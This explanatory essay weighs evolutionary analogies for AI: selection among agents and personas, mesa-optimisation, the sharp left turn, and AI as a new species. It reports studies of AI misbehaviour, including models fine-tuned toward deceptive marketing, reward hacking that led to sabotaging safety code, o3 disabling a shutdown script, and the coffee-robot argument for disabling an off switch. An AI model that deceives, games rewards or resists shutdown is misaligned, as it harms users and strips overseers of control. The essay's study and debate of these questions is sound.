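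Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran a related test with newer models, different games and larger groups. They asked three models to write selfish and public-spirited strategies as computer code, and simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. Users compared their earnings with those of random others and tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever had earned more. This is a form of selection, because users get these combinations from one another and the ones that earn more tend to be copied more.

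In one of the games, each player either keeps one coin or puts it into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of her own coin and loses the other half. In a group of 64, she gets back about 0.03 of it and loses the rest. Small groups also make it more likely that contributors will be grouped together. If half of all players contribute, one in eight contributors will be in a group of four with three others, and that group will do well enough for others to copy it. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of contributors.

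At the end of the simulation, 40% of users in groups of four were public-spirited, and welfare was 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. The other two games also ended with mostly selfish users and poor results in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues assume that users copy whatever benefits them and have no loyalty to a product. Their agents can neither communicate nor recognise one another, so reputation, which donors could consider in Vallinder and Hughes's game, could not affect the results.

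### Models tuned to win

A company can train a model directly on whatever wins customers, without waiting for selection among agents. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for a product, campaign statements for a candidate or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different biographies, who chose between the messages. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the winning messages and, in a second version, also on the audience's comments. The optimisation was deliberate, but nobody wanted its side effects.

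The most striking figure in the abstract is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The table shows results for the version with comments, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
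| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the changes were subtle. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check them against the product descriptions.

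Winning and deceiving were less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but hardly more persuasive, winning about 50.5% of contests against the untrained model. Llama's posts won more attention while containing less disinformation. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results came from different training runs. The sales gain came from the version without comments, in which deception rose by 5.7%. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training had made the pitches more appealing to people as well, but this check didn't test whether the false claims were the reason.

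The title of El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which competition forces everyone to sacrifice things they value. El and Zou tested whether an incentive to win leads a model to make such sacrifices, but not whether rivals push one another to make them. In training, each model competed only with its own drafts. No rival lost customers and lowered its standards in response, and no buyer returned a product that didn't match its description.

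### Users who wanted a model back

Real users can also affect which models last. In August 2025, their protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o days after replacing it with GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* reports that Sam Altman, announcing the model's return, said OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep older models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that he promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

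Altman's remark about usage describes a selection pressure, since it means popular models stay in service longer. The protests may have mattered more for GPT-5. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Altman also promised to give it a warmer tone, so a quality users missed in the old model could spread to its successor. OpenAI's staff would still be choosing that quality deliberately, as breeders do.

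The loudest users may also be a small minority. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

### Personas that users copied

In the clearest proposed case of selection by users, people copied personas that a chatbot had adopted. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that claimed to have awakened, wrote mystically about spirals and encouraged users to spread the word. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a surge that April, mostly among GPT-4o users. Some users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats. Others saved "spores", longer files from which someone could recreate a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

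Seeds could in principle evolve, because their wording varies, people can copy them exactly, and people probably copy some more than others. But Lopez didn't measure how often people copied any seed, so there is no evidence that the most effective ones became more common.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, without a systematic sample or published counts, so her post can't show how common the personas were. She lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, and people with those traits may be more likely to post about conscious machines. She says it is still unclear what she was looking at.

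The personas may not have spread mainly by copying. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. One reason for thinking so is that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. Users of the same model might well get similar mystical talk without any contact with one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the messages they bred also kept returning to consciousness and resonance, whatever belief the messages were meant to spread.

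One commenter objected that Lopez treats people as hosts and hardly asks what they believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being needs help has an ordinary reason to post its messages, and calling the persona a parasite adds little to that explanation. Lopez answered that a willing host can still be harmed. She had said little about individual users' delusions, partly to protect them from hostile attention, so readers cannot check her impression that most of the relationships were harmful.

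A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, makes the idea easier to test. It argues that what gets copied is the pattern of text, so a persona may be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads at users' expense. It predicts that distinct strains will appear, and that those that spread through public posts will do more harm than those that depend on a long private relationship. According to the post, if the personas all still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Checking this would require a dated collection of seeds and a count of how often people reposted each one, which neither post provides.

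## Does human evolution show what goals a trained AI will have?

Selection among prompts, agents or personas changes which AI systems become common. A more famous argument uses human evolution to predict what goals a single system will have after training. Human genes spread by leaving more copies than their rivals, yet hardly anyone today tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. People eat unhealthy sweets, use contraception and devote years to music or mathematics. If evolution rewarded only reproduction but produced minds that care about other things, then training an AI to be helpful might produce a mind that cares about something other than being helpful.

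People who make this argument usually say that evolution selected for *inclusive genetic fitness*, the number of copies of its genes that an animal passes on through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. A taste for sugar raised fitness when sweet food meant ripe fruit. Our ancestors did not know that genes existed, so they could not have eaten fruit for the sake of their genes, and they evolved a liking for the taste instead. In a supermarket, that liking leads people to ice cream, which does little for their fitness.

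### From a possibility to a near-certainty

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the argument's vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for the ones that score best on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that do well on the developers' objective. If the resulting model also works by searching, it is a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek word for "below"), and it has its own objective, which no programmer wrote. Many models need not be mesa-optimisers, just as a bottle cap does no searching even though its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle.

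Suppose developers train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for red things will earn the same reward as one that heads for doors, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will go to the furniture. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later showed this kind of failure in a real agent, which they trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin.

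In the comparison with evolution, natural selection corresponds to training and the human brain to the mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only that a trained system's objective can differ from the one developers trained it on. In a footnote, they called the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and did not expect it to withstand close scrutiny. An existence proof shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often it does.

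Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses the comparison to forecast that some AI will eventually master subjects far from anything in its training, much as people reached the Moon without being selected over generations for rocket engineering. He calls this the *sharp left turn*, and he expects the system's good behaviour to fail at the same time. For comparison, apes ate because they were hungry. People can now understand that eating serves their genes, but they still don't eat for that reason, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

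Soares's explanation doesn't depend on evolution. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons are useful whatever a system is trying to do. Nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, which would conflict with any habits of obedience it had learned. He concludes that, by default, capabilities will generalise further than alignment, and that developers will lose their ability to direct the AI. He thinks people could solve the problem as they have solved other hard scientific problems, but that hardly anyone is working on it.

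In September 2025 Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their main conclusion is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. *IABIED Book Review* quotes a stronger thesis from the book, that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

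In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the evolutionary argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, knowing that natural selection shaped humans would not have let anyone predict that they would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception, and training likewise tells us little about what an AI will want once it is far more powerful. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the crucial step, that AI will be seriously misaligned however people train it, "barely justified". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers an analogy where it needs evidence.

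If we can't predict what an AI will want, we also can't predict that it will want something fatal to people. So the book's argument also needs the premise that most goals leave no room for people if a powerful enough system pursues them. Soares gave this premise on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that AI systems that didn't care about people and used the world's resources for their own ends would tend to kill people as a side effect. The premise is not absurd, since people have driven many species to extinction this way, but the human taste for ice cream isn't evidence for it.

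### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

Training an AI could resemble either the evolution of the brain or the learning that a brain does during its owner's life. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, favors the second comparison. He compares the human genome to the code that programmers write, a person's learning to a training run, and an adult to the trained model. Engineers then take evolution's place, but they choose the learning method and rewards deliberately, whereas the genes behind hunger and pain arose by trial and error. Byrnes points out that people invented the well-known learning algorithms rather than finding them by automated search.

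Pope (2023) makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. People who like ice cream were born with new brains that learned their tastes in the modern world, not on the savannah. In AI terms, they are a second training run on different data. So unlike Langosco's agent, they don't show how a model that has finished training would behave in an unfamiliar setting.

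*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that the genome has a much harder job than training. The genome holds about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte, and has to build a brain with about 100 trillion connections that will work wherever the child is born. According to the essay, a genome could not make every adult want something as abstract as spreading their genes. Training, by contrast, sets a model's weights directly. Human evolution would then show at most that developers can't determine an AI's goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, and nobody proposes to do that.

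Learning within a lifetime doesn't guarantee that the learner will adopt the goals it was rewarded for, since some children whose parents reward honesty grow up to lie. To make the worry more precise, Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines a designer called Ev who sets out about 100,000 years ago to create humans who will spread their genes. She gives them a brain that can learn and sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the drives still work, but people are doing things she never imagined. They explore video games instead of their surroundings, and they take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

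As in Byrnes's preferred comparison, Ev designed the drives on purpose and left the rest to learning, and the result still surprised her. But she left humans alone for 100,000 years, which no developer would do with an AI. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a big difference, but he doubts that people could keep up with an AI that constantly makes discoveries, because each discovery creates options that nobody considered during training. The dispute then depends on how much work people will leave AI to do unsupervised, which we can't learn from human evolution.

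### The human leap

The argument for a sharp left turn also uses human history as a precedent for an abrupt gain in ability. Pope thinks our ancestors' leap had a cause that AI development lacks. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Humans began to pass on some of their learning through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If just one ten-thousandth of that learning entered the culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These figures are guesses, but even if only one part in ten million entered the culture, it would still advance more than 100 times as fast.

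Pope argues that to repeat this leap, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective ignored human aims, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that shaped it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. Developers already put most of their computing into one large training run, so they have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but he wants forecasts of that to be based on evidence about AI.

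Pope goes further and says that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. Pope has the better case on the human leap itself. If the leap happened because culture removed a bottleneck, and AI has no such bottleneck, then AI lacks the condition that produced it. His explanation may be incomplete, though. One reader pointed out that human progress sped up again after people took up farming, long after they had developed culture.

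Byrnes thinks Pope focuses on how people share ideas and neglects how they discard bad ones and build on good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field might go far beyond its training. Software can check the AI's proofs in mathematics, but in law or military strategy the AI would need good judgement of its own. This is a serious argument for rapid progress, but it is about what research requires and does not depend on humans having evolved.

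Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as models improve. He listed eight methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the advances to break any of the methods, though he urged researchers to test the combinations. His list doesn't rule out Soares's prediction that alignment will fail after an abrupt advance, because the advances Pope listed were gradual.

### Did people miss a target?

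Kaj Sotala, one of the writers Byrnes answers, disputes the argument's assumption that evolution had an objective that people then failed to adopt. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits change with the surroundings. Selection favoured dark peppered moths when soot blackened English trees, and pale ones when the air cleared. In people, selection favoured many particular desires, including those for food, sex and the welfare of their children, and people still have them. Even the wish to limit family size is old, since foragers who could not carry another infant often let it die. Sotala draws the mildly hopeful conclusion that an AI that developers consistently train towards one thing may hold to it more firmly than people hold to any one of their competing desires.

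Sotala is right that people did not abandon their old desires, but a lasting desire can still have new results. The wish to protect people from disease is ancient, yet the campaign that eradicated smallpox was unlike anything our ancestors did. An AI could likewise keep exactly the tendencies it learned in training and do something unprecedented with them, good or bad. Byrnes adds that hardly anyone explicitly wants to spread their genes. If people did, they would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Developers, unlike evolution, write down an objective, so asking whether an AI has missed its target makes more sense than asking whether people have.

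In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell (2023) accepts that evolution had a target and argues that humans hit it. He estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. A simple count supports him, since there are about 8 billion people and perhaps 250,000 chimpanzees. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn minds away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that stopped breeding, and he knows of none.

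One reader replied that selection favours genes that increase their share, whatever happens to the total number of copies. Suppose a gene starts in 1% of a million animals, with one copy in each carrier. Carriers always outbreed their neighbours, but they also exhaust the food supply. The population falls to 10,000, all of them carriers. The gene's share has risen a hundredfold, but there are still 10,000 copies. Cannell answered that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

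Neither measure explains why humans did so well. Farming, sanitation and vaccines multiplied the population. People adopted them to get food and keep their children alive, which also helped to spread their genes. When people's wishes have conflicted with spreading their genes, as with contraception, they have followed their wishes, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. An AI might similarly serve its developers well for a long time without sharing their goals, if its goals and theirs happened to require the same actions.

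### Imitation and "commercial evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks animals are a poor guide to language models. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said developers were building "ghosts or spirits", because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that animals developed fear and a drive for status because they had to survive, breed and deal with rivals, whereas a language model learns first by predicting human text and then by earning rewards on set tasks. Companies also test versions on users and keep those that bring more people back each day. Karpathy says "commercial evolution" shapes models much more than biological evolution.

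By this account, known pressures should explain much of how a model behaves. Imitation should give it human manners and faults, task rewards should teach it to guess what the grader will reward, and tests on users should make it seek approval. Some evidence, including GPT-4o's flattery and the o3 checkpoints that became more responsive to their grader, supports the last two predictions. However, the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

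Karpathy also uses these pressures to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal faces many tasks, and failing at any of them can kill it, so selection favours all-round competence. A model isn't eliminated for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", so its abilities should be strong where training examples or rewards were plentiful and weaker elsewhere. In October 2025 he reported that coding agents wrote routine code well but kept misunderstanding his unusual project nanochat because they defaulted to conventional approaches. Agents have improved since, so this example illustrates the pattern better than it describes current limits.

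Animals are less evenly competent than Karpathy suggests. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by heading for the brightest horizon, and on developed beaches they crawl towards street lamps instead. Models also miscount letters partly because they process text in chunks of several letters and don't see the spelling directly. Developers can add training for any failure that becomes notorious, so the tasks that models fail at change over time. The prediction still gives companies a reason to test an agent on their own unusual work before choosing it, because a high score on common tasks may not carry over.

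### What trained models do

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars. The average hardly matters once there are reports from the war itself. According to the essay, human evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now study actual models.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explained that they wanted the flawed code for a security class.

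Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned reward. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

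These experiments support the general warning, because training on one behaviour changed others in ways developers would not want. But the changes were not arbitrary. Betley's model wrote flawed code in both versions of the experiment, but for different reasons, and what it learned seems to have depended on what kind of assistant would write such code for each reason. This fits Karpathy's emphasis on imitation better than it fits selection among apes. Researchers could also find the cause and change the training, whereas nobody was overseeing the evolution of our ancestors' taste for sugar.

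Similar training methods can produce models that behave very differently. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat, while gpt-5.6-luna nearly always did. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though it doesn't reveal either model's goals.

Soares would probably not count much of this against his forecast. He wrote that models would do better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, though he couldn't say in advance which thresholds. He admits that sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late. He may be right, but if good behaviour in current models isn't evidence against his forecast, their bad behaviour is only weak evidence for it.

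### Evolution and training, feature by feature

| Feature | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process selects or adjusts | Genes, which shape drives and ways of learning | Weights, which produce the model's behaviour directly |
| What counts as success | Leaving more copies than rival genes | Predicting text, then scoring well on tasks that developers choose |
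| Information per step | Survival and number of offspring, for all of an animal's genes together | An error for every word in text prediction, but often one score for a whole task in reinforcement learning |
| Who watches | Nobody | Developers, using tests and some tools for looking inside models |
| Correction midway | Nobody intervenes | Developers can stop, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the rewards |

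The difference in information between training and evolution depends on the kind of training. When a model learns to predict text, its error is measured at every word, and the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each of its billions of weights. A child's survival, by contrast, is a single result for some 20,000 genes. But an agent that works for hours and receives one score gets much less information relative to the work it does. Developers now do more of this kind of training than when Pope wrote, so the comparison with evolution has become somewhat better in this respect.

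A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* accepts that training differs from natural selection but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson. That holds for the modest conclusion that Hubinger and colleagues drew, since one clear case is enough to show that a process that selects for certain results can produce a mind with other goals. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. The human case also shows that a tendency that works well in one environment can have very different results in another, which is a good reason to test models outside their training conditions.

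The differences do matter to Soares's forecast of what will happen by default. How often and how far a system's goals go astray may well depend on how much information each step provides, who is watching and whether they can intervene. The forecast therefore has to rest on his separate claim that training pulls capable systems towards accurate thinking but not towards their developers' goals. Experiments on models can test at least part of that claim.

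The near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't follow from human evolution either, because it also requires that unintended goals would almost always be fatal to people. Carlsmith examines one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An AI with strange tastes might be safe enough if it reliably followed instructions and left people in control.

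## Is AI a new species, and what would follow if it were?

People who call AI a new species are rarely making a point about classification. The best-known definition, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, describes a species as a group of populations whose members breed with one another but not with other groups. AI models don't fit that definition, but neither do bacteria, and biologists have proposed more than twenty others. Writing another that included AI would teach us nothing new about AI. The word matters because of what people conclude from it. Some conclude that AI will endanger us as we have endangered other animals, some that it will be our partner, and some that it will and should replace us.

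### The gorilla problem

This danger is usually called the *gorilla problem*, a name the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

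Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has a similar worry. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he agreed that humans would become the second most intelligent beings on the planet. He thought AI systems might take over and said it was "not clear we can stop them ever wanting to".

Gorillas depend on us. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, largely because people paid for guards and vets. The gorillas had little influence over the earlier decline or the recovery.

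Intelligence alone may not explain our power over other species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A single person without tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain as much as intelligence does. Carlsmith's most important objection is that people can control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He still thinks it is dangerous to create agents much more intelligent than we are.

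The comparison also leaves out motive. People harmed gorillas because they wanted meat and farmland. A more intelligent species that wanted nothing from gorillas, and nothing that gorillas needed, might have left them alone. To infer from the gorilla's position that AI is dangerous to us, we need a reason to think AI systems would want things that conflict with our survival.

### Do people and AI need the same things?

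One possible reason, from ecology, is competition for resources. In 1960 the ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized the *competitive exclusion principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It means that two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same way can't coexist indefinitely in a stable environment.

The winner isn't necessarily the species that grows fastest. Suppose that each member of a species reproduces at a rate that rises with the amount of food, R, and dies at the rate m. A common formula for net growth is

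μR/(K + R) − m,

where μ is the highest possible rate of reproduction and K is the amount of food at which reproduction reaches half that rate. The population stops growing when food falls to

R* = mK/(μ − m).

Suppose m is 0.2 for both species. One has a μ of 1 and a K of 10, so it breaks even at 2.5 units of food. The other has a μ of 0.5 and a K of 2, so it breaks even at about 1.3 units. The second species keeps growing and eating after food has fallen too low for the first. The fast breeder therefore dies out, although neither species attacks the other.

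Writers who call AI an invasive species usually have in mind something like the spread of grey squirrels in Britain. Since people brought them from North America in the 1870s, greys have replaced the native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. They take much of the same food and carry a virus that kills reds but seldom harms greys. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes this kind of replacement as largely ecological. A newcomer can displace a native species without evolving, so an AI population could in principle displace people even if it never met Lewontin's conditions.

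Most species introduced to new places are not known to cause harm. In 2023 IPBES, an intergovernmental scientific body on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 species that people had established outside their native range, and found evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them. Even harmful invaders seldom drive native species extinct by competition alone. The ecologist Mark Davis argued in 2003 that introduced predators and diseases had caused many extinctions, but that there was little evidence that introduced competitors had.

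People need food, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, while AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling. Their needs overlap mainly in electricity, land and some of the water. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. This demand is enough to raise some households' bills, but not to threaten anyone's existence.

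A small overlap could become a large one if growth never stopped. Data centres used about 0.05 terawatts on average in 2024, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The agency's projection implies that data centres' energy use will double roughly every five years. At that pace, they would need as much energy as all of that sunlight in a little over a century, and would compete with crops long before then. No trend continues that far, so the calculation only shows that today's abundant energy wouldn't protect people from a population that expanded without limit.

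Companies currently decide how many data centres to build, and they build them to earn money from customers, who are mostly people. The spread of grey squirrels doesn't depend on red squirrels in this way. The exclusion argument becomes relevant if AI systems can acquire resources for themselves, or if the companies that run them stop needing human customers and workers.

Horses are a better warning than squirrels in that second case. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell because owners stopped feeding and breeding animals whose work no longer covered the cost of keeping them, not because tractors competed with them for food. People are in a stronger position than horses because they can own property and vote, and they value one another for reasons other than work. How well they would live depends on whether they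 keep those rights, which can't be predicted from competitive exclusion.

### Does a drive to dominate have to evolve?

Other writers use evolution to draw the opposite conclusion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals needed a survival instinct because they had to compete. AI systems never went through natural selection, so "intelligence and survival are decoupled" (quoted by Boudry), and intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

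Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, put the argument more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), writing that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". He argued that living things have evolved to take part in a battle for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.

LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a wish to dominate. But the fact that AI systems didn't evolve doesn't show that they will lack such a wish. Aircraft can fly even though they didn't evolve wings as birds did. To show that AI will not seek power, LeCun and Zador would have to rule out ways other than evolution that a system could come to seek it.

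One such way is *instrumental convergence*, in which agents with very different final goals often benefit from the same intermediate ones. Transpolitica compares these intermediate goals to money, which helps people whether they want better healthcare, education or travel. An AI system with almost any goal has similar reasons to obtain computing power, to stop people from changing its goal, and to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described such tendencies in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea. Russell (2019) summarized it as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*.

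A robot can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose that a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else, including staying switched on, and that there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch first. A robot that chooses the higher number will disable the switch unless it would lose more than 0.01 points by doing so.

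The argument can also cover agents whose goals we don't know. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others available. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four, there is a 75% chance that it will want to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems concern agents that choose perfectly, and cover the full range of possible goals. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the theorems don't give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown.

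LeCun has replied to Russell that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since a system that translates one sentence and then stops has little to gain from power. But a system that runs a company for a year has more to gain, and customers want systems that can do this. Andreessen's point that people own and control AI is less persuasive, because such an agent would have a reason to evade that control.

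Self-preservation of this kind should differ from an animal's. It should end when the task does, or when the drawbacks of staying on outweigh the benefits. It should also not matter which copy survives, so an agent might readily accept shutdown if it knew that another copy would finish the job. An AI that still tried to preserve itself after its task was complete would need another explanation, such as imitation of people who fear death, or training that rewarded persistence.

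In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. The model disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the script in 7. The model did this without an evolved survival instinct, but the experiment doesn't show that it reasoned as the coffee robot does. Reinforcement learning may simply have taught it to get past whatever kept it from finishing a task. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

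Instrumental convergence can also favour a machine leaving its off switch alone. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes Russell's remedy, which is to make a machine uncertain about its true objective so that it defers to people. In a simple example, a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 6 points on average if the owner knows whether the plan is good, because the owner will then stop it only if it is bad. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than going ahead if e is below 40%. The remedy weakens as the robot becomes surer of itself or as people's judgement gets worse relative to its own.

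In *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hinton argues more from ancestry. Competition between groups of our ape ancestors, he said, made people loyal to their own tribe and nasty to others, and a race between companies to build the smartest AI would also produce beings that "aren't nice". The comparison is incomplete, because tribal loyalty could spread when members of a group lived or died together, and competition over intelligence doesn't in itself reward AI systems for loyalty to one another. Hinton's other complaint, that hardly anyone is working on making AI care about people, doesn't depend on the comparison, since developers who work only on intelligence leave an AI's motives to chance.

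The psychologist Gary Marcus rejected Hinton's premise. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus thinks developers are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of real beings. He may be right about current models' inner lives, but the coffee robot doesn't need an inner life to be dangerous. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) attributes the danger to the AI's competence, as when a person plays chess against a stronger program.

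LeCun and Hinton disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both expect AI to have something like drives and want people to design them. Hinton wants developers to give AI a "maternal instinct" because, Fortune (2025) reports, a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The Decoder reports LeCun's reply that this was a simplified version of his own plan, in which engineers build in guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. LeCun compared these to the instincts that evolution gave animals. Whether AI is dangerous depends on how well developers can design such drives, and on how much power they give a system before they know how well the design works.

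### Partner or component?

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, drew a friendlier conclusion in an April 2024 TED talk. He said that AI should "best be understood as something like a new digital species", and that people would come to see AI systems as companions and partners. He asked his audience not to take this too literally. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that companies should build AI for people, not to seem like a person.

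Calling AI a new species doesn't support the forecast that it will be a companion to people. Most pairs of species have almost nothing to do with each other, and some that live closely together are parasite and host, such as head lice and people. An assistant may well become a good companion, but that will be because its maker designed it well and didn't profit from making its users lonely or dependent.

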